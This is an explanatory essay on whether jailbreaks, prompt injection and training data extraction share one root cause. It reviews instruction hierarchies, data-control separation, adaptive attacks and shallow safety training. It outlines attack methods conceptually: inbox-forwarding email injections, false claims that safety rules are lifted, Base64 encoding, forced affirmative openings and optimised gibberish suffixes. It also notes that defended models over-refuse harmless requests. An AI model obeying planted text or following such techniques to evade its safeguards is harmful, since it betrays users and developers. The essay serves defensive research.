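# Are jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data extraction one underlying failure?

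## The three attacks and what a shared cause would mean

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data extraction are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model follows as an instruction; researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or the output of another tool. Training data extraction means getting a model to output long passages of its training data, verbatim or nearly so. In their usual forms, all three attacks work through text the attacker supplies and don't involve breaking into a computer.

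Because of that resemblance, some researchers look for a single flaw behind several of these attacks, while others treat them as separate problems with separate fixes. If all three attacks share one flaw, repairing it would protect a model against all of them. Otherwise, a developer can spend years on one attack without making the others any less effective.

### How an assistant model is made

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability, p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), for every token that might come next. Here x_t is the next token, and x_1, …, x_{t−1} are the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces that token. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. A model's behaviour therefore depends only on the context, chance in picking tokens, and the model's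 weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training, the first stage, in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next word in massive collections of text. The resulting base model can write fluently, but it hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on which is likelier in the kind of text it learned from.

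NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the later stages of training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on a small, carefully written set of ideal assistant replies, still training it to predict the next token. Then they collect human comparisons between replies, train a second model to predict which reply people prefer, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. These later stages include safety training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests and follow its developer's policy. Safety training adjusts weights that already contain what the model learned in pre-training, and NIST notes that attackers can target safety training to recover abilities the developer meant to curb.

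The conversation format is also a product of this later training. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, language models can continue any input, but OpenAI has fine-tuned its own on text formatted as conversations in which the model plays the assistant. Every message has a role, a label for its source: system, developer, user, tool or assistant. The role also determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. Under OpenAI's rules, tool outputs and text quoted inside a message have no authority of their own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and not follow them directly.

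Those rules are about messages, but the model does not receive messages as separate objects. Software converts them into tokens and joins them end to end. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the result as a single continuous stream divided by role labels. The labels are themselves tokens in the stream. When the model computes its next token, it uses both the text of an email and the instructions for handling emails, and the label between them has only as much effect as training has given it. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor enters data that a database runs as a command.

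### One email assistant, three attacks

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates attacks on language models with an email assistant, which can serve as the example for all three attacks here. A company builds an app on another firm's model. The company's instructions, called the system prompt, come first in the context. They describe the model as an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. When a user asks for the latest email, the app fetches it and adds its text to the context under the tool label.

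In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Suppose the user asks for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and the model refuses. The user then falsely announces that the safety rules no longer apply, or puts the request inside a story, and the model writes the email. The attacker controls only the user's message. The jailbreak breaks a rule that the developer trained into the model's weights, and Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often contradicts no particular instruction in the context. The people harmed are those who later receive the email, who had no part in the conversation.

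Now make the user innocent. A stranger sends the user an email containing a sentence that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the stranger's address. The user asks for the latest email, the assistant reads it, and the inbox goes out. This is indirect prompt injection, and the attacker has never opened the app. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, spell out the attacker's position: such a person can write anything at all into the data that the assistant retrieves, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request, the weights or the software that runs the assistant. The broken rule is that retrieved text informs and does not command, and the victim is the user. Nothing is wrong with forwarding emails as such. The user might have asked for it, so a model trained only to refuse harmful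 requests could see nothing here to refuse. (Authors draw the border between these two attacks in different places, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injection, namely those in which a user's text impersonates a more privileged role.)

In training data extraction, someone opens the same assistant, pastes in the beginning of a text that was probably in the training data, and gets the model to continue it. If the model has memorized the text, meaning that its weights store it, it may output the rest word for word. NIST describes cases in which models completed a passage about a person with an email address, a phone number or a location. It also describes how researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and having the model extend it repeatedly. Attackers can extract more if they already have more of the text, and larger models are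 more susceptible. The attacker again controls only the user's message. The people harmed are those who wrote the text or appear in it, most of whom will never have used the app.

The broken rule is hardest to identify in training data extraction. If a developer has trained the model not to recite private or copyrighted text, extraction defeats that training much as a jailbreak would. But a base model has had no such training, and pre-training rewards it for completing familiar text.

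System prompt extraction is a fourth attack, easily confused with training data extraction. A user gets the email assistant to reveal text in its current context, such as the app maker's instructions. This can be very easy. NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The attack doesn't involve training data, so if the app maker deletes a password from the system prompt, it can't be revealed this way in later conversations. Text stored in the weights, however, remains there in every conversation and every app that uses the model.

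NIST groups system prompt extraction and training data extraction as "information extraction", and Wang and colleagues group them as "privacy breach". This makes sense for sorting attacks by what the attacker wants, but it misleads anyone looking for causes. Wallace and colleagues report that their training improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. That training dealt with conflicts between instructions, and system prompt extraction is such a conflict because app makers often tell a model not to reveal its prompt. The 63% figure is not evidence that the training also protects memorized text.

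### Four meanings of "one underlying failure"

People who say that these attacks share one underlying failure may be claiming any of four things:

- A shared enabling condition: something without which none of the attacks could happen.
- A shared internal mechanism: the same process inside the network is at work whenever any of the attacks succeeds.
- A shared training flaw: one mistake or omission in training left the model open to all of them.
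- A shared remedy: one change weakens all of them and leaves the model able to do its job.

Problems can share an enabling condition and have little else in common. A burglar with a hook can fish car keys off the hall table through the letterbox in a front door, a fraudster can post a fake tax bill through it, and cold air can get in. All three need the hole, but they work in different ways and involve different mistakes by the householder: leaving keys within reach, paying bills without checking them, and fitting a flap that doesn't close. Moving the keys does nothing about the fake bill. Screwing the flap shut would stop all three, but it would also stop the post, so a remedy should count only if it leaves the thing being fixed usable.

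Jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data extraction all depend on a model that reads whatever text arrives and produces a likely continuation. The attacks are the same in that sense, but this shared condition doesn't give developers anything to repair, because removing it would mean building a model that reads no text.

The interesting claims are about training and mechanism. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues argued that jailbreaks, prompt injection and system prompt extraction work because models aren't trained to rank some instructions above others. Ye and colleagues propose a shared mechanism for prompt injection and the jailbreaks that resemble it. Neither claim covers memorized text, so both could be correct even if training data extraction has a separate cause.

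### The removal test

Experiments can disprove claims about mechanism and training. If the three attacks share a cause, removing it should weaken all of them, though it may not stop them, since an attack may have other ways to succeed. Researchers can therefore pick a candidate cause, try to remove it (by retraining the model, altering its internal activity or changing how text reaches it), and run all three attacks before and after. If only one attack weakens, either the cause was not shared or the intervention failed to remove it, and researchers would need further work to find out which.

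The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken some common comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

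A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging the replies. One method translates the request into a language scarce in training data, such as Zulu or Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock phrase of refusal counted as a success, but 2.7% when a second language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. The researchers reviewed 50 of these replies from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

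Repeating an attack also raises its chance of success without improving the attack itself. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

The three attacks also have different criteria for success. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, prompt injection when it carries out the attacker's task, and extraction when it outputs a passage that matches the training data. A 30% success rate for jailbreaks therefore isn't comparable to a 30% rate for extraction. The removal test has to compare each attack's own success rate before and after the removal, with the same judge and the same number of tries.

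It also needs attacks that are strong enough. A static benchmark uses the same attack texts against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the attack for a particular defence, usually by watching how it responds and trying again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. One of the defences was spotlighting, which uses markers to show the model which text to trust. The attack success rate against it was as low as 1% on a static benchmark and above 95% with an adaptive attack.

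Other measurements give a smaller gap. He and colleagues took the worst result for each of several injection defences on one small model. The average rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases picked for their vulnerability and the static figure from 420, so the selection may explain part of the rise.

Static results can make unequal defences look equal. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), spotlighting let through 7.0% of static jailbreaks on one model, and a simple reminder of the model's safety obligations let through 8.0%. Adaptive attacks raised those rates to 31.3% and 16.3%. A low static rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections to fit each defence, the static attack succeeded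 only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. For the removal test, a fall on a static benchmark is therefore weak evidence, because the model may have learned to recognise those particular texts while the cause remains.

### Two ways the test can mislead

A defence can block the harm without fixing its cause. Suppose the email app requires the user to confirm before it forwards anything. The stranger's sentence still makes the model try to forward the inbox, but the user clicks "no". The attack's success rate drops, even though the model is as easy to steer as before.

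*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks from a program built to revise its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked the model's replies before they reached the user and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter did not change the model. NIST describes a similar approach to design, in which engineers assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output and limit what that output can lead to. This is sensible engineering, but the filter's success is almost no evidence about why the attacks work, because it would have lowered their success rate whatever the cause.

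A model can also resist several attacks at once just because it refuses more of everything. Suppose new training makes the email assistant refuse half of all requests at random. If jailbreaks used to succeed 40% of the time, injections 60% and extraction 10%, the rates are now 20%, 30% and 5%. This result would pass the removal test because all three attacks weakened together, even though the training removed none of their causes.

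Milder versions of this do happen. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. They also note that a model that never followed instructions in less privileged text would be safe from injection but much less useful.

The mistake is fairly easy to catch with prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate and a refusal leaves it undone, whereas a refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak. He and colleagues therefore report two more figures beside the attack success rate: how often the assistant finishes the user's task under attack, and how often it does so without an attack. In the *AutoDojo* results, a detector called PIGuard cut the success rate of static injections to 0.0% on every model, and three other defences cut it to single digits, often with a substantial loss of usefulness that the attack success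 rate alone would not show. Jailbreak and extraction experiments need a similar control, such as checking whether the model still answers harmless questions about dangerous chemicals, or still recites a Shakespeare sonnet on request.

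## The view that models do not check who may give instructions

The most developed proposal for a shared cause is that the attacks succeed because models do not enforce instruction authority, the right of a source to have its instructions followed. An employee who gets an email from a stranger demanding the company's files knows that strangers can't give such orders, but a language model that reads the same email may obey it.

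### The case for a missing check

Wallace and colleagues, who wrote their paper at OpenAI, see an attack as one party to an application overriding another. In indirect prompt injection an outsider overrides the user, and in system prompt extraction the user overrides the company that built the app. They trace both of these attacks, and jailbreaks too, to a single mechanism, "the lack of instruction privileges". (Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful and call it one of the underlying causes.)

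Wallace and colleagues compare the model to a computer with no protection between programs. A normal processor runs the core of the operating system in kernel mode, where code can read any memory and control any device. Other programs run with fewer rights and must ask the operating system for anything sensitive. If everything ran in kernel mode, a downloaded game could read the owner's passwords without first finding a flaw. They argue that language models currently work this way, because every instruction runs with full rights, whoever wrote it.

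Their remedy is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority so that the model ignores a lower source's instruction when it conflicts with a higher one's. The comparison makes this remedy sound firmer than it is. A processor enforces its modes in hardware, so no program can get into kernel mode through persuasive wording. A model trained on a hierarchy only tends to favour some sources, and an attacker can look for words that overcome that tendency.

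Still, the account explains many jailbreaks, in which users claim a rank they don't have. For example, a user may announce that the safety rules no longer apply and then ask for a phishing email. The account can also cover subtler cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model not to let lower-ranked text influence how it interprets higher-ranked rules, whether through commands, moral appeals, logical arguments or role-play. On this reading, a user who presents a forbidden request as part of a story is trying to decide how the developer's rule applies, which users have no authority to do. There is also direct evidence that models rank sources badly. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models in *Position, Role or Label?* and found that, on some tasks, a policy sent first in the top-ranked role prevailed over conflicting instructions less often than the same text sent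 first as a labelled user message.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) makes the claim more broadly. It lists requests for disallowed content, attempts to reveal private information, and prompt injections in online data, and attributes failures in all of these situations to the same root cause: "the model may follow the wrong instruction."

In its statement, OpenAI refers to "private information" but doesn't mention text memorized in training, such as a phone number. Including memorized text would bring training data extraction under the same cause, but the secrets in the training tasks released with the statement include PINs and passwords written into a higher-ranked message, and getting a model to reveal those is system prompt extraction.

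Several different faults can lead a model to follow the wrong instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studied the written reasoning of three models and separated three faults that produce the same bad response for the user. A model may overlook or misstate a relevant instruction, it may identify both instructions but rank them wrongly, or it may rank them correctly in its reasoning and then write a response that breaks the ranking. How often each fault occurred varied widely between models and tasks. The root cause OpenAI names could therefore be several causes, even within prompt injection.

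### The rule, stated exactly

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's statement, turns the hierarchy into a formal rule that ranks messages in the order system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the model's provider, and developer messages from the maker of the app.

Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the source at rank i. Then go down the ranks, starting from the top:

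- If some response is in both Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, the responses that are in both.
- If there is no such response, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, and the rule discards that source's constraint.

The model should give a response from the set that is left at the end.

Suppose there is no developer message, the system message limits answers to one word, the user asks for French, and a web page fetched by a tool contains a request for a long paragraph. The set starts with everything the model could write. The system's constraint reduces it to one-word responses, and the user's constraint reduces it further to single French words. No single word is a long paragraph, so applying the tool's constraint would leave the set empty, and the rule discards that constraint. If the user asked whether Lyon is in France, the model may answer "Oui".

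The result depends on how finely one divides the constraints. Suppose the user asks for 200 words in French and the system asks for one word. If the rule treats the user's request as one constraint, all of it conflicts with the system's request, so the rule discards the French as well as the length. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model's behaviour, so a request to translate something and keep it concise counts as two instructions. Under that definition, the rule discards only the request for 200 words and keeps the request for French.

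The rule has a more serious problem with ordinary prompt injections. The assistant can show the user the email containing the instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and also forward the inbox. That response satisfies both the user and the stranger, so the set isn't empty, and the formula, taken literally, requires the assistant to forward the inbox.

The formula needs an addition to stop this, and OpenAI's researchers have proposed two. Wallace and colleagues count an instruction as misaligned, and so not to be followed, if it is merely unrelated to the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car sales bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation. The *Model Spec* gives tool outputs no authority unless a higher source delegates some to them. Either addition protects the inbox, but the model then has to do more than settle conflicts. It also has to judge whether an instruction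 is related to the task, or whether a higher source meant to authorise it.

### Requests that conflict with nothing

Suppose a user asks the email assistant for a phishing email, and the system and developer messages describe it only as an assistant that reads and writes emails. A phishing email is an email, so the request is compatible with those messages, and the rule therefore requires the model to comply.

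Wallace and colleagues concede this gap when they say that jailbreaks often contradict no earlier instruction, and their test shows it more clearly. They put the jailbreaks in the system message, the highest rank in their hierarchy. Their trained model resisted more of these jailbreaks than the untrained one, but not because it had correctly judged that the attacker's rank was too low.

Memorized text fits the rule even less well. A user pastes in the opening of a news article and asks the model to continue it. The system message doesn't mention news articles, so the final set of allowed continuations includes the rest of the real article, word for word, along with a vast number of invented endings. The rule doesn't favor any of them, so which one the user gets depends on what the model's weights make likely. If an attacker pastes the opening into a base model without any instruction, the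 rule has no instructions to rank.

Some later papers make a narrower claim. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) says that prompt injection, system prompt extraction and jailbreaks can be analysed as failures of the hierarchy when they produce behaviour that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* includes only "many jailbreaks". These versions are easier to defend, but they leave some jailbreaks unexplained.

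### Writing down the missing rule

Defenders of the account reply that if no instruction forbids phishing emails, the provider can add a rule against them and rank it above all other instructions. Guo and colleagues propose this for jailbreaks, putting a safety policy in the system prompt so that a harmful request becomes an ordinary conflict in which the policy overrides the user.

The *Model Spec* goes further and places its most important safety policies at a level called root, above every message, including OpenAI's own system messages. In one of its examples, a system message says the model is in a special testing mode and should ignore all safety policies, and the model should still refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes a request for help making a bomb as a case where a hard boundary outranks the user.

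The repair can also cover memorized text. One root rule requires the model to respect creators' rights. In OpenAI's example, a developer says that the model is a library assistant and may output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a story about four bunnies, the model should still decline and offer a summary. Another root rule covers private information, so the model should give a public official's office number but not their personal number. With these rules in place, jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data extraction can all be described as cases where the model follows a lower-ranked request instead of a higher-ranked rule.

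This scheme works well for a company deciding how its product should behave, but it weakens the case for a single cause because preventing these failures now depends mostly on the policy rather than the ranking. Somebody must decide what counts as harmful, and the model must recognise harmful cases. The *Model Spec* says that the model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, and it admits that people could misuse the second answer. A model that draws this line in the wrong place has misjudged the request, even if it correctly identified who was asking and how much authority they had. Similarly, to obey the rule against reciting a book, the model has to recognise that the words it is about to produce belong to somebody else's text.

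The repair also makes the account too easy to satisfy, because any unwanted behaviour becomes disobedience to a top-ranked instruction once someone writes that instruction. If a provider adds "never make arithmetic errors" at root level, then under the account a wrong sum and a prompt injection have the same root cause, without either being explained. To be informative, the account has to identify a particular failure in how models compare sources and predict that fixing it will weaken the attacks.

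OpenAI's practice suggests that ranking instructions and enforcing safety policy are at least partly separate jobs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that aspects of behaviour such as instruction-following and safety boundaries often require different techniques and fail in different ways. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because a simple program can't grade them objectively. They then tested the trained model's safety with a written safety policy in its system prompt, and found that it had become safer. This is good evidence that hierarchy training helps when there is a written rule to enforce, but much weaker evidence that it helps against a jailbreak that breaks a rule no message contains.

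### Data and commands on the same path

NIST's point that language models have no separate channels for data and instructions belongs to an older line of argument in computer security, which puts the fault in a system's design, before any question of how developers train it. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) begins with the example of AT&T's phone network, which in the 1960s carried the commands for its switches along the same path as callers' voices. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a payphone gave free calls, and the phone hacker John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't prevent this kind of attack altogether until a new system, introduced in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel that callers' sounds couldn't reach.

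Schneier, a writer on computer security, puts prompt injection in the same family but thinks it is harder to fix. People want a language model to change what it does in response to the text it reads, so mixing data and commands is part of what makes it useful. He thinks somebody will eventually work out how to separate the two, and that defences will be piecemeal until then.

This account is persuasive for prompt injection but less so for jailbreaks and training data extraction. If a model had one channel for commands and another for data, it would no longer mistake a stranger's email for the user's commands. But the user who asks for a phishing email is the attacker, and is entitled to use the command channel. Schneier includes training data among the data that mix with commands, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. In training data extraction, however, nobody turns data into a command.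 The model reproduces text from its training set, such as a news article.

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, repeat the claim that a model processes a planted instruction with the same authority as a system command. Yet they describe prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate steps of a longer attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the system, and jailbreaking then gets past the safety training so that the model does things it would normally refuse. If planted text already has the authority of a system command and must still jailbreak the model, then safety training can block a message that has the highest authority a message can have. A defender of the authority account could answer that root rules outrank system commands, but this is the same repair as before, with the same serious drawback.

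### Measuring the separation

Researchers can test how well models keep instructions and data apart. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example with no attacker. They told a model acting as an email client never to act on commands found in emails, then asked it for a summary of the emails. One was from a colleague who wanted a reply with the subject "Confirm", and the model sent the reply.

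Their definition treats a model as a function g(s, d) of two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They take an extra instruction x, called the probe, and place it once among the data and once among the instructions. The separation score is the average, over many choices of s, d and x, of

D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

where D measures how much the model's responses differ between the two placements. A model that just joins its two inputs together receives the same text both times, s followed by x followed by d, so its score is zero. A model that obeys the probe only when it is among the instructions gets a high score.

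Nobody can compare every response a model might give, so Zverev and colleagues chose probes whose answers are easy to recognize. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the response, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score is based only on the probes that a model answers when they are among the instructions. It is the share of these that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

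They ran 9,160 such items on nine models of the time. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and the more capable models did not do better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Explaining to GPT-4 which part of its input was data raised its score to 95.3%. Fine-tuning the seven open models raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they carried out when the probes were real instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the models following fewer instructions of any kind.

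The low scores aren't all failures, though. Zverev and colleagues put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, but developers train chatbots to answer users. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot that answers a user's question about crows may be doing its job. They also set jailbreaks aside as a different problem, so their results support the authority account only for prompt injection.

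A follow-up paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), gives data a kind of separate path into the model. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, which is normally the same wherever the token occurs. ASIDE groups the numbers for each data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Fine-tuning then teaches the model to work with the rotated tokens. The rotation marks every data token from the first layer of the network onwards, and an attacker can't forge or remove this mark by typing.

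Marking the data cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks. But marking doesn't solve the problem the way the new telephone channel did, because the marked text still passes through the same network, and the weights still determine how much it affects the response.

### When following the document is the task

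ASIDE works only if the software can tell in advance which tokens are data. This is easy for a program that summarises emails, because the emails are always data. Zverev and colleagues leave aside the general-purpose assistant, which would have to work out the role of each piece of text as it went along. Wallace and colleagues simplify the problem in a similar way. They accept that a website link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score is a legitimate instruction, but they trained the model to ignore every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use.

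People often do want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a recipe, the notes on a form or a program's installation manual. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that coding assistants should normally act on README and AGENTS files, where programmers leave directions for people and for AI agents. It explains that a user who asks for a new feature has implicitly delegated authority to those files. Because no message records the delegation, the model must infer it with "context, common sense, and careful judgment". It should trust an AGENTS file in the project's own folder more than a stray text file among the downloads, and should not trust a random web page at all.

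Even when a user explicitly delegates authority to a source, the assistant may still have to judge which of the source's instructions to follow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page so that it mixes genuine advice with directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Both are on the page the user authorised, so the assistant can't tell them apart by checking the source. It is supposed to notice that the malicious directions contradict normal security practice and ask the user before acting, which requires some knowledge of security and of what a company is likely to want.

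Instructions and data can therefore be defined separately for a program with one fixed job. For a general assistant, the best available definition is that a piece of text is an instruction if the user, or someone with more authority, wants the model to act on it. This definition is coherent, but it means the same text from the same source can be an instruction in one case and data in another. Suppose a README file says to run the tests before saving any changes. If the user has asked for a new feature, that sentence is an instruction. If the user has asked for a German translation of the file, it is data. A permanent label on the file would be wrong in one of these cases.

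## The view that any part of the context can displace trained behaviour

A model has to infer from the rest of the context whether a sentence in a README file is an instruction, and an attacker can add text to that context. According to the context account, this dependence on context is the weakness. Trained behaviour, such as refusing to write a phishing email or ignoring commands in a web page, is only a response to the context, so new text anywhere in the context can displace it.

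The weak form of this view is that a model's output depends on its whole context, so anyone who controls part of the context can search for text that produces the output they want. The strong form adds that such text exists because safety training changes the base model only shallowly, and an unusual context can undo its effect.

### Searching for text that works

Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* whether people who can type whatever they like can get a model to do anything it is technically capable of. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight model with extensive safety training. Having the weights let them calculate how changing each token of an attack would affect the probability of a chosen output.

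Call the attack x, the chosen output t, and the text before and after the attack a and b. The search looks for the x that minimises the average, over many possible surrounding texts, of

−log p(t | a, x, b),

which is small when the chosen output is likely. A program tries hundreds of token substitutions, keeps the best one and repeats this up to 3,000 times. The winning text usually looks like rubbish, with stray brackets, scraps of code and half-words from several languages.

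In the simplest test, the target output was a string of random digits. The model never produced it in response to an ordinary message but always did after a 256-token attack. No safety policy forbids random digits, so it's hard to see this as a defeat of safety training in particular. A 64-token attack got a car dealer's chatbot to promise a refund in every trial, despite instructions never to give one. Another attack raised the average length of replies from 128 tokens to 6,019. The method also produced texts that made the model refuse, whatever the topic of conversation.

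Geiping and colleagues also report "extraction" attacks, but these reveal the system prompt, not training data. The difference matters because the search needs a target output. An attacker who wants random digits can supply them as the target, but someone extracting training data doesn't have the text they want. For system prompts, the researchers solved this by optimising one attack on a set of known prompts and then trying it on unseen ones. Their best version recovered about 90% of the text. An attack on memorised text would have to generalise in a similar way.

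The searches had limits. Attack length had to grow roughly in proportion to output length, and perhaps faster. The researchers couldn't find text that would push the model's internal numbers out of range and crash the computation, and they struggled to build attacks from invisible characters alone. Some models also recovered partway through a reply and wrote objections to what they had just produced. Even so, Geiping and colleagues concluded that free text input allows almost any outcome and that "there might be no fix for this."

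They had full access to the weights and mostly faced models with no added defences. Nasr and colleagues show that search also works under harder conditions, since their adaptive attacks got past all 12 published defences they tested. All their attacks repeat a loop that proposes some texts, scores the model's responses and uses the most promising texts to make the next batch. A gradient calculation, a second language model, an evolutionary algorithm or a person can drive the loop. The more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69% of them.

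The loop worked against both jailbreak and injection defences. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% on a static benchmark. Some of the defences only added text to the context, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. The weak form predicts this, because such a defence is itself part of the context.

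Jailbreaks and injections may exploit several weaknesses, even though the attackers used one search procedure to find them. Nasr and colleagues describe both as instances of a problem that machine learning researchers have studied for a decade. But much of that research was about image classifiers, which mislabel a photograph after an attacker makes tiny changes to its pixels. Image classifiers have no instructions to rank and no safety training to override, so if vulnerability to search is the shared cause, it isn't specific to language models. The winning texts also differed from one defence to another. Some impersonated a system message, some put a harmful request in a thriller plot, and some presented the attacker's task as office policy.

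### Safety training as a thin layer

Most of the research behind the strong form of this view concerns jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two against the third. One such attack tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing those. After the phrase, a refusal is unlikely, because people seldom agree eagerly and then decline. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers.

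The second reason is mismatched generalization, meaning that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read and follow requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a jumble of letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained few or no such requests, so it followed them without refusing. The authority account doesn't easily explain this, because the user's rank and request are the same as before and only the encoding has changed.

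Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 drawn from the developers' own safety tests. (Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.) Those models have long since been replaced, but researchers still use the two ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalization to combinations of attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies outside anything safety training covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two ideas more cautiously, as a prominent hypothesis, and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well understood.

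Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tried to find out where the layer is thin. They took the base and safety-trained versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma, and compared their predictions at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_safe(v) log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)],

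where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. The divergence was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

A model can appear safe because of the first few words of its reply. Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests in one benchmark. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to give full instructions. Conversely, when the researchers started a safety-trained model's replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

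Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't write ones that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored only on the replies it generates. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

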